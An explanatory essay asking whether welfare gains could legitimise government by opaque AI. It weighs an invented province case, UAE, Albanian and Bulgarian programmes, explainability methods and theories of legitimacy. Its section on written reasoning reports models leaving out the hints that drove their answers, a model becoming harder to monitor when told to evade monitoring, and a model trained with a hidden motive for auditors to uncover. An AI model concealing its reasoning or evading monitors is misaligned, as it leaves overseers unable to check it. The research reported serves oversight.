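# Whether good results can justify government by AI systems whose reasoning cannot be fully explained

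## Delegated authority, unexplained reasoning and legitimacy

Governments use artificial intelligence to answer citizens' questions, check tax returns and prepare tenders, and a few have announced that AI systems will settle some public business on their own. Many of these systems learned their behaviour from data, and often neither the officials who use them nor the engineers who built them can fully explain a particular output. Political philosophers have long argued over what gives anyone the right to rule, and some say that good results do. AI now raises the question of whether a system that makes people better off could thereby gain the right to govern them, even though nobody can fully explain its decisions.

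An invented example, the province case, gives the question a definite shape. A province of one million people lets an AI system set benefit levels, clinic budgets and bus routes. After two years mean life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, has risen from 6.8 to 7.0. Officials can show anyone the totals. They can't say why the clinic in one valley got more money while the clinic in the next valley got less, and the developers can't either. That makes it an opaque system, meaning one whose particular decisions nobody can fully explain. (No such province exists, and nothing that happens in it is evidence of what real systems can do.)

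### From advice to decisions nobody reviews

Delegation means giving a system the power to settle public decisions rather than advise the people who settle them. There are steps between the two, as a clinic's budget shows. A system gives *advice* when it forecasts how many patients will come, and a budget officer can read the forecast or ignore it. It makes a *recommendation* when it proposes the budget figure, which has no force until the officer signs. With an *appealable decision*, the figure takes effect as soon as the system issues it, but the clinic can ask a human to overturn it. With an *unreviewed decision*, the figure takes effect and no human reviews it.

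A quick way to tell these apart is to ask what happens if every human involved does nothing. If the system only advises or recommends, no budget goes out. If it makes decisions that can be appealed, its budget goes out, and it is now the clinic rather than the official that has to act. Delegation in the strict sense starts with appealable decisions.

However, a formal approval step can overstate how much the humans do. An officer who signs 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and if the system is opaque, she has little except her own hunch to check the figure against. A recommendation can therefore become an unreviewed decision without any change in the rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight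 required. Appeals have a related problem, because a clinic that cannot learn why its budget fell will struggle to say what was wrong with the decision.

The scope of delegation matters as much as the step. A machine that renews passports with no human review holds very little power, because the law has already fixed who gets a passport, whereas one that sets benefit levels decides how a province treats its poor. In the sense that matters for the province case, a system has governing authority only if it has the last word on questions where people disagree about priorities. The invented province has given its system this authority in full, but no real government examined below has done so.

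### The United Arab Emirates

The largest programme is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves instead of only answering questions. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gave the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Taken literally, this means delegating decisions to AI on a scale no government has tried.

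The first four agents, which the government launched in May, are more modest. They cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes them mostly as help for staff, with the procurement agent supporting procurement teams and the customer-service agent giving human employees quicker access to information. In these roles the agents offer advice or, at most, recommendations. The programme also reaches into policy work through a strategic track that covers foresight, policies and government performance. The official Huda Al Hashimi gave the programme's slogan as "Human leads, AI enables", ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

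Public services come closer to delegation. The government issued a design guide for them in August, and Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) lists its main protections. An agent has to explain the steps to the user and get approval before it acts, the user can object or make corrections, and a human employee takes over exceptional cases. The applicant's approval covers what the agent does on their behalf, but not the state's decision. So a simple renewal that an agent completes from end to end would be an appealable decision, and the right to object would be the applicant's main protection.

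Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, set out the clearest limits at a conference in Dubai on 14 October. He said officials had mapped all government services and judged that about 70 per cent could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30 per cent the risk of a mistake was too high, and the government was "not even looking at them". Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* reports that he said every federal agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions for continuous audit by humans and other AI systems, and that when an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. He also drew a red line against agents making any decision that affects a person's livelihood.

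That red line would rule out the province's system, since benefit levels affect people's livelihoods. It is the best evidence of how far the UAE is from handing over governing authority, but it is a minister's statement on a conference panel, and the reason he gave for it may not last. The rule applies "especially at this point", he said in Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), because "we don't know the true capabilities of technology". Anyone who accepts that reason should expect the line to move as the systems prove reliable. Tax auditing is already fairly close to the line, since an audit can force a small business to close, although the agent's official role is to improve data checks and the description doesn't specify who makes the final assessment.

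Ministers are also under pressure to adopt the systems quickly, because the April announcement made the speed of adoption part of how the government assesses them. Under the framework that the cabinet approved in May, teams under each minister or head of entity carry out the change and also set the targets and indicators for judging it, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Gulf News reported in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that a self-assessment mechanism will help determine whether a system counts as agentic. A ministry could therefore reach its 50% target with systems that hold hardly any power or a good deal of it, and the headline figure would be the same.

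By late November the official wording had softened. The strategy that the cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to the state news agency's report, WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This change is weak evidence, because press offices use such phrases loosely. The strategy also aims to halve the time that operations and strategy-making take, and from March 2027 a single agent named Mira is to let anyone ask for a government service in ordinary language. These targets measure speed, quality and coverage, but not the number of decisions that agents now make alone, which would be more useful to know here.

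Al Olama said that the government focused more on whether AI improves people's quality of life than on savings or productivity. This bears directly on the province case, because a government that judges its systems that way is collecting the kind of evidence that a claim to rule by results would depend on, even if nobody in the UAE has made such a claim for an AI system.

### Albania and Bulgaria

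Albania has gone furthest in nominally delegating authority to an AI system. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot from the state's online services portal, and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". DW reported that the official list of the 16-member cabinet did not include Diella. A decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

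Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant passages of two presidential decrees. The court dismissed the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges found that Diella is an AI tool for processing procurement data faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They also set out a more important general principle, that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to public bodies and officials. Responsibility for anything an official does through an AI system stays with whoever holds the legal power, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) also reports.

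So Diella has no legal powers. The court held that the deputies' grounds gave it no jurisdiction, and it left open whether the appointment is constitutional. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes this, but headlines about the opposition's defeat tend to omit it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

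Diella's practical role is about as limited as its legal one. A year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications, as ABC Color reported in *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Prosecutors have accused officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders, though ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella's platform to do so. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the government's account in MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026). Diella now handles about 20,000 interactions a day on the services portal, where it finds the right service for a user and helps prepare the document,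 according to a promotional video from November that 24 Ore covered in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

The plans also limit AI to making recommendations. Under the procurement model Rama presented in November, AI will analyse risk and prepare documentation (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, an earlier account of the design, describes a human procurement expert reviewing each of Diella's recommendations before it becomes official. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand (Albeu, *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*).

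Bulgaria's council of AI systems has an advisory role. It might come to strongly influence the people it advises, and that influence deserves watching. But those people still make the decisions and can ignore the advice, so the council has no authority over anyone.

### Three sources of opacity

People call a system opaque for at least three reasons, and the remedies differ. One is secrecy, where somebody knows how the system works but won't tell, perhaps because a vendor wants to protect its product or a ministry fears that applicants will game the rules. A court or legislature can end the secrecy by ordering disclosure.

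Another is complexity. Suppose the province ran its benefits on 40,000 hand-written rules and published every one. A patient reader could understand each rule, but nobody could hold enough of them in mind to see why a given family's payment fell by a tenth. Disclosure doesn't help much with this problem, though time and expert staff help up to a point.

The last is learned patterns that people cannot follow. Training adjusts a very large number of a machine-learning system's internal values until its outputs score well. Nobody wrote a rule that favours one valley's clinic over another's, and an engineer with full access may find only a long calculation that corresponds to no reason a person could state. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) draws a similar division, except that its middle category is the public's lack of technical training. How far engineers can explain learned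 patterns is a technical question with its own literature.

Real systems mix these sources of opacity. The UAE's federal platform will offer ministries both commercial models and open-source models that run on the state's own infrastructure. With a commercial model, company secrecy may add to the difficulty of explaining learned patterns. An open-source model removes most of the secrecy, but its learned patterns are still hard to explain. Rama's promise of a process that bidders can check by hand addresses secrecy well, but it would do much less for a bidder who lost because of a trained model's risk score, since the bidder would see the score without a reason for it.

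### What legitimacy means

Political power is legitimate when those who exercise it have the right to do so, whether or not people believe they do. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) found that writers on automated decision systems focus mostly on whether decisions are fair and say little about why those in control of a system are entitled to make them. Writers who do discuss legitimacy often confuse it with public acceptance, or with other good qualities such as fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency.

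Public acceptance, or perceived legitimacy, is the belief of the governed that power over them is rightful. Surveys can measure this belief, but it can be mistaken. People may accept a ruler who has no right to rule or reject one who does. Even if 90 per cent of the invented province's inhabitants approved of its system, they could be wrong about its legitimacy.

Legality is a separate matter. Power is legal when valid law authorises it, and the Albanian case was entirely a dispute about legality. Legal power can still be unjust, since unjust regimes have usually had statutes. If the province's assembly had set up its system by a flawless statute, the allocations would be lawful, but a critic could still argue that no assembly has the right to hand such choices to something nobody can question.

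Accuracy is the most tempting justification for an AI system's authority, because an accurate system seems to have earned it, but whether skill can ever confer a right to decide is a separate question. Suppose the finance department of a neighbouring province is better at budgets, and it starts setting this province's bus routes and sets them well. Most people would want to know who asked it to. The department's skill is a good reason to hire it or copy it, but anyone who thinks skill also gives it the right to decide would need to argue for that.

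Stone and Mittelstadt's complaint applies to writers who move from "accurate" to "legitimate" without noticing, but it doesn't refute a philosopher who distinguishes the two and openly claims that accuracy gives rise to legitimacy.

Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, or government *by* the people, from output legitimacy, or government *for* the people. Choices have input legitimacy when they reflect what citizens want, typically through elections and debate, and output legitimacy when they solve common problems effectively. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, which had weak elections and, its defenders said, useful policies. The province's rise from 6.8 to 7.0 is the kind of result that supports output legitimacy, but it would not be enough for Scharpf, who also tied output legitimacy to institutions that guard against the abuse of power,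 such as accountable officials and independent experts. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process between citizens' wishes and the results, including its openness, and this is mainly where an opaque system falls short.

Instrumentalism is the philosophical view that the right to govern depends only on how good the results are. On this view, elections, hearings and published reasons matter only as far as they improve results. If an opaque system reliably did better without them, an instrumentalist would have no grounds for objecting to it. The argument that measured welfare gains justify giving such a system governing authority starts from instrumentalism.

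Proceduralism is the view that the right to govern depends at least partly on how decisions are made and by whom. Proceduralists can care a great deal about results, but they deny that results are enough. They need not reject the province's system out of hand. If voters had chosen it after an open debate and could remove it at the next election, it would meet many of the usual procedural demands. The argument would then be about whether voters can knowingly authorise, and later judge, a system whose particular decisions nobody can explain to them.

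## How far an AI system's reasoning can be explained

The invented province's engineers can reproduce every multiplication that led to a clinic's budget and still be unable to explain the budget to the clinic's manager. A full explanation would have to describe what actually produced the decision and be short enough for a person to understand. No method available in 2026 reliably produces such an explanation for the decisions of a large AI model.

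How much can be explained also depends on what someone wants explained. A decision-level explanation covers why one case came out as it did, while a system-level explanation covers the system's goals, data, rules, tests and authorisation. The province could have very little of one kind of explanation and quite a lot of the other.

### Models simple enough to read

The most direct remedy is to avoid opaque models. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that anyone making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. Such models are usually either short or built with a constraint, for example that the output must rise whenever a certain input rises. Shortness helps because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

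Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. CORELS, an algorithm that searches data for if-then patterns, produced three rules based on age and number of past crimes, and she reports that they predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

A judge using the three rules can see exactly why a defendant counts as high-risk and what the rules leave out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 answers has an independent 1 per cent chance of being entered wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), and a judge can't tell from the score which forms those are.

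A person can follow every step of a readable model's calculation, but the steps don't show why age predicts arrest, or whether a court should hold a person's age against them. Readable models are also hard to build for some kinds of material, such as a claimant's letter, which nobody can interpret with a few fixed rules. And companies have little reason to sell a model that a customer could copy onto an index card, which Rudin considers a major obstacle.

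### Explanations after the fact

Engineers can probe an opaque system from outside once it is running. Suppose the province's system cuts one family's benefit from 800 to 720 euros a month. *Feature attribution* divides the 80 euros among the facts in the family's file. LIME, a common method, runs many slightly altered copies of the file through the system and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP, another common method, starts from a baseline, usually an average case, and adds the family's facts one at a time. Each fact's share is the average amount it adds across every possible order.

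Suppose that only two facts matter, a rise in income and a move to a new address. The rise alone would have cut the payment by 20 euros, the move alone by 10, and the two together cut it by 80. Income adds 20 euros to the cut if it is counted first and 70 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 45. The move adds 10 or 60, so its share is 35. The two shares sum to the full 80. But a letter giving the family only these shares would leave out the fact they would most want to know, that 50 of the 80 euros come from the combination.

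Rudin's objection goes further. Many of these methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading the explanation can't tell whether their case is one of those.

A simple model built to explain a complex system can match the system's outputs while relying on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If she is right, the scores could still be unfair, but a court would have to fix a different problem.

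A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result, such as "If your income had not risen, your payment would have fallen by only 10 euros." Engineers can check this by running the system on the altered file, so Rudin's argument about imitations doesn't apply. The weakness is that someone has to choose which change to report. "If you had not moved, your payment would have fallen by only 20 euros" is just as true, but it points the family towards a different remedy.

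In *Beyond Transparency*, a study of how governments explain algorithmic decisions, Zeynep Pamuk notes that existing methods typically produce only a few of the possible counterfactuals, meaning changes that would have led to a different decision. Whoever selects them gains power over what people do next. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to quit alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents could hardly refuse and would have no way to examine the advice. A true explanation can also make no sense to the person who gets it, for example if it cites a parent's shopping habits.

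### The reasoning a language model writes out

Many language models now write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is itself an output of the model, and it may not match the calculation that produced the answer. It still looks like the ideal explanation to an official, because it is in plain language and concerns the case at hand.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Averaged over the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and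 DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. If the province's system had a rate like Claude's, and an address lowered the payments of 1,000 families, about 750 of them would get reasons that left the address out.

Planted hints are artificial, and both models are now old. The artificiality is the less serious problem, because *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planting anything. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model justifies the same answer to two logically contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length did better than other models but were still not entirely faithful.

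Faithful reasoning can also leave out information an inspector needs. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which suffers when the text omits key factors, even if the reasoning appears faithful. For example, a benefits letter could truthfully describe how income affected the payment without mentioning that the address affected it too.

The newest evidence suggests that monitorability can get worse as models improve. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's technical documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI has no obvious motive to exaggerate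 such a finding about its own product. However, it based the finding largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

Future models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. This is a forecast, but a government that relies on written reasoning should take it seriously, because a supplier's next upgrade could make that reasoning less informative while improving every other measure.

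### Reading a model's internal representations

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by examining the calculation itself. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers called activations. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a way to translate some of these numbers into words. They measured how a tiny change in a layer's activations would affect the model's final layer, at that point in the text and at later points, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

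$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activations in the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. Multiplying activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's own procedure for turning numbers into words gives a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to produce.

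Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The readout from its middle layers contains the word "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is better evidence than a feature attribution can give, because the researchers showed that changing the supposed intermediate step changed the answer.

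The method can put only part of the system's activations into words, and that part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of their variance. But it matters more than that figure suggests. In a related experiment with 90 questions, swapping only the readable part of a concept redirected 61 per cent of answers, compared with 28 per cent for swapping only the remainder.

Still, some processing seems to bypass the readable part. While a model worked on a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues infer that routine processing can run without the representations they can read. Calculating hundreds of thousands of benefit payments is routine work, so a benefits office's system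 might do it without those representations too. The experiments didn't cover a model trained for such a job, so this concern is untested.

Another limit is that the readout lists concepts without showing how they are related. An inspector who saw "income", "address" and "reduce" would not know whether the system had reduced the payment because of the person's income or their address. The researchers don't claim that the method is enough to monitor a model.

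Two months earlier, the same company released a tool that produces whole sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to put activations into words and another copy to rebuild the activations from those words. A description is judged by how accurately the activations can be rebuilt from it. To test the tool, the researchers used a model they had trained to have a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with the tool identified the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, even without access to the data that had implanted it, while auditors with other interpretability tools did so less than 3 per cent of the time.

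That is progress, but the failure rate is still at least 85 per cent on a problem with a known answer. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims. The family whose benefit was reduced, however, needs to be able to rely on a single claim about its own case.

### One family's benefit and the whole system

Suppose the province has kept the family's file and an exact copy of the system as it was on the day of the decision. Without these, even the easy questions below become hard. (If the system's output varies from run to run, officials also have to repeat each test many times and report how often each result comes up.)

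| Question | Could officials answer it today? |
|---|---|
| What did the system have on file about us, and was it correct? | Yes, from the saved file, which the family can check. |
| Would our payment have fallen if our income had stayed the same? | Yes, by changing that entry and running the system again. |
| How much did each fact count? | Roughly. The shares depend on the method and can hide combinations. |
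| Is the reason in the letter the real and complete one? | Not reliably. Tests may expose a false reason, but they can't show that nothing is missing. |
| Why does moving house matter so much for a family whose income rose? | Usually not, if the system learned the pattern from data. |
| What did the developers train the system to achieve, and who approved it? | Yes, if the province kept records and the supplier discloses its part. |
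| Did families in our valley lose more than others? | Yes, by comparing payments. |
| How often did the system make errors in tests? | Yes, for the kinds of case that somebody tested. |
| How will it treat a family unlike any it has met? | No. Officials can only try invented families and see. |

The first five questions are about a single decision, and the answers stop when the family asks for a reason instead of a fact. Questions about the system as a whole get better answers, mainly because people made the choices involved and anyone with the payment records can count the effects.

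Pamuk separates five things that a government might have to justify: the result in one case, the decision rule, the choice of what to optimise, how well training achieved that goal, and the system's effects on society. Counterfactuals and disclosures about the model deal mostly with the result and the rule. She wants governments to concentrate on the other three, where officials can connect technical choices to political aims. A justification also has to show that a choice was right by some standard, and a readout of the model's activations cannot show this.

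Explanations of the system as a whole also leave gaps. "The developers trained it to raise life satisfaction" describes what they rewarded, but the system may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied life satisfaction in the training data. Good average results also do not show whether a particular decision was right. If the system made errors in only 2 per cent of tests, the family would still not know whether its own case was an error. Similarly, the central log that the UAE plans for its federal agents could record everything an agent did and still not explain why the agent did it.

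### Whether readability costs accuracy

If a readable model worked just as well, the province would not need one whose reasoning cannot be fully explained. Rudin calls it a myth that models must be less readable to be more accurate. She writes that complex and simple models often show no significant difference in performance when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she and her colleagues tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. They gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the faults they found in the data, which is much easier with a model that people can understand.

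Her evidence is good for the problems she worked on, but it comes mostly from a few fields. The COMPAS result is also weaker support than it looks, because rearrest depends on many things that aren't in any file. When even the best prediction is poor, a simple model can easily match a complicated one.

On the other side, Pamuk writes that more accurate algorithms are also more opaque, but she gives no measurements. The evidence for such a trade-off is stronger for images and language. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks designers can build some readability into such models without losing accuracy. For open-ended work with text, no short list of rules performs nearly as well as a large language model. Astra is both more capable and harder to monitor than Sol, which also fits a trade-off, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing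 them can't show that one change caused the other.

Whoever wants to use the opaque model to set the family's benefit should have to justify it, because simple models tend to do well on data such as income, rent and household size. Where letters matter, a language model could extract a few facts from them, the family could check those facts, and a published rule could then set the payment. The extraction would remain opaque, but anyone could compare the extracted facts with the letters.

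Rudin's evidence concerns predictions, which can eventually be checked against what happened. The province's system also chooses between funding clinics and bus routes, and no later record will show what the right choice would have been. So the province can't infer from her results whether a readable system would also have raised life satisfaction from 6.8 to 7.0. To find out, the province would have to run a readable system in some districts and compare the results.

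## The argument that good results give a right to govern

Suppose the province runs that comparison and the opaque system wins. Mean life satisfaction stays at 6.8 in the districts with a readable system and reaches 7.0 in the others. The opaque system's supporters could then claim that it has earned the right to go on governing. Spelled out, their argument from results has four premises:

1. The right to govern rests on how well the governed fare.
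2. Rulers owe the governed nothing further that an opaque system cannot give them.
3. The welfare measure tracks how the governed fare, also under pressure and over time.
4. The system caused the gain, and the public can know this.

The argument needs all four premises. Premise 1 is that improving people's lives gives a right to govern, and premise 2 is that nothing the system fails to provide can cancel that right. Premise 3 is that a higher number means better lives, and premise 4 is that the system caused the improvement. If a good harvest caused it instead, for example, the improvement would give the system no right to govern.

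The later sections test premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 comes first because, if it is false, even perfect evidence of a gain would not give the system a right to rule.

Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. One can tell them apart by imagining that the system could explain every decision truthfully, completely and in terms anyone could follow. An objection that would no longer apply, such as John Danaher and Seth Lazar's argument that people must be able to find out why a system governs them as it does, is about opacity and bears on premise 2. An objection that would still apply bears on premise 1, and it counts just as much against a system that could explain its decisions this way.

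### Government as a tool

Instrumentalism is the most direct defence of premise 1. Richard Arneson writes in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019) that "any political regime is a tool", and he thinks it should be judged only by its consequences compared with those of the alternatives. He supports democracy only because he expects it to produce the best results. In an earlier paper, *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, he argued that when a democracy is legitimate, it is legitimate because over time it has better consequences for people than any feasible alternative.

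In Arneson's main example, five strangers are in danger on a mountain slope so steep that they have to rope themselves together, so they need a single plan. Three are experienced climbers. The other two have never climbed, and they demand an equal vote because the plan affects everyone equally. The three refuse, and they get their way because they are stronger. Arneson sides with the three. He argues that nobody has a right to share in a decision if their involvement makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

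He then changes the story to test whether his conclusion depends on some special feature of it. He still finds no right to a vote if the snow is soft and a mistake means broken bones or a cold night instead of death, or if the descent takes the rest of their lives. He also lets the novices leave the rope if they like, so the climbers restrict them for the sake of the others, not for their own good.

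Another example explains why people might have a duty to obey. A boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers have the lifeguard training to organise a rescue. Everyone has a duty to help effectively, so they have a duty to follow the lifeguards' orders. In the province, a rich resident may have a duty to help pay for clinics in poor valleys. If only the system can organise that help well, the resident may have to accept its budget.

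Both examples are persuasive partly because everyone on the mountain and the beach wants the same thing. The province's inhabitants disagree about whether clinics matter more than buses, and skill at budgeting does not settle that disagreement. The climbers also have track records and the sunbathers can see who the lifeguards are, whereas the province would have to establish that its system is competent. Arneson calls the mountain case an illustration, not an argument.

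On Arneson's view, the province's system has a claim to govern only if it does better than every feasible alternative, so doing better than the past is not enough. If life satisfaction is 7.0 under the system but would have reached 7.1 under an elected assembly that used the system only as an adviser, the system has no claim. Even a bad ruler who let life satisfaction fall to 6.6 would have the right to govern if it would have fallen to 6.5 under every alternative. Arneson accepts this kind of result.

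He also denies that competence gives anyone a right to rule. Even unselfish rulers who knew every important political truth might make people's lives worse, because voting may encourage public spirit and a willingness to cooperate, and losing these could harm a society more than better laws would help it. So on his view the right to rule belongs to a political arrangement, and only until a better one becomes feasible.

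Finally, instrumentalism is broader than premise 1 because it leaves open which results count. These could include rights, the distribution of resources or whether people relate to each other as equals. Someone could accept all of Arneson's reasoning and still deny that a rise in life satisfaction is the right kind of result.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz reached a similar position by asking instead what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Hugo Cyr's *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* divides the theory into three theses and tests them on algorithmic decisions.

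The *normal justification thesis* gives the basic test. A person should accept an authority if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Suppose that 40 clinics in the province share a fund of 20 million euros. Every manager has reason to treat her patients well and to leave enough for the other clinics, but she doesn't know how much they need. If each manager spends the 600,000 euros she thinks right, they will spend 24 million and the fund will run out. A manager may therefore serve both her own patients and other people's better by accepting the system's figure than by using her own judgement.

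According to the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives mainly on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs. For the clinics, these reasons include illness, distance and cost. If the system gave one clinic less because its patients rarely answer the life-satisfaction survey, it would violate the thesis, even if the figure happened to be about right. Cyr mostly worries about failures of this kind, such as a system that may be trained to optimise the wrong thing, learn from biased data or mistake a correlation for a cause. Its data may also include people who use public assistance but omit those who rely on private insurance.

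According to the *pre-emption thesis*, the manager should let the figure replace her own weighing of the reasons, rather than treat it as one more reason to weigh. Suppose that when she and the system disagree, the system is right four times out of five. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, she will be wrong in four out of five of those cases, just as she would be without the system.

This makes Raz's theory unusually compatible with opaque systems. If people have to check the reasons behind every directive, they are not treating its source as an authority. Cyr raises this point and replies that procedural fairness may still require explanations, because someone who wants to contest a decision needs evidence and has to understand it.

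Even so, a rise in the average does not show that the system passes Raz's test, because the test applies to each person and each kind of decision separately. The system could have authority over a clinic manager's budget but not over a bus company that knows its routes better than the system does. The average could also rise while thousands of people did worse at what they had reason to do.

Raz also exempts matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well, such as choosing a spouse. Cyr thinks some public decisions are similar, and he calls authority over them *existential*, in contrast to *functional* authority over practical tasks. He thinks it matters less that such decisions are right than that they are "our decisions" and that a responsible moral agent made them. He holds that no issue belongs to either category by nature, so people have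 to decide which issues to treat as existential. A province might leave bus timetables to the system but insist on deciding for itself whether to close the last clinic in a shrinking village.

Some critics think the theory has a more general problem. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. If a general overthrew the province's assembly, for example, and then issued the same budgets, following them would help the clinic managers as much as before. Most people would still think that his right to issue them differed from the assembly's.

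### Rule by the most competent

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund makes the strongest case he can for it and then rejects it. The case starts from two modest claims, that some political outcomes are better than others and that some people are better than others at bringing them about. Together, these claims seem to give an important reason to leave political decisions to those people.

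Aristotle objected that even the wisest person usually decides better with others than alone. The best student in a class would get a lower mark on a test than a team of her and the next few. John Stuart Mill's proposal avoids this problem. He wanted every citizen to vote, so that decisions would benefit from many perspectives, but wanted educated people to have extra votes. People can also agree much more easily on who has a degree than on who is wise, and hardly anyone denies that education helps people govern well.

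Estlund rejects the proposal because he thinks rulers must be able to justify their power in terms that nobody has reasonable grounds to reject. Suspecting that the privileged group has a damaging bias can be a reasonable ground, though being annoyed at not being king is not. He grants that an educated population will govern better than an uneducated one. But it doesn't follow that giving more votes to the educated part of a mixed population will improve decisions, because that part may have other traits that cancel the benefit. For example, educated people might be more racist than the rest.

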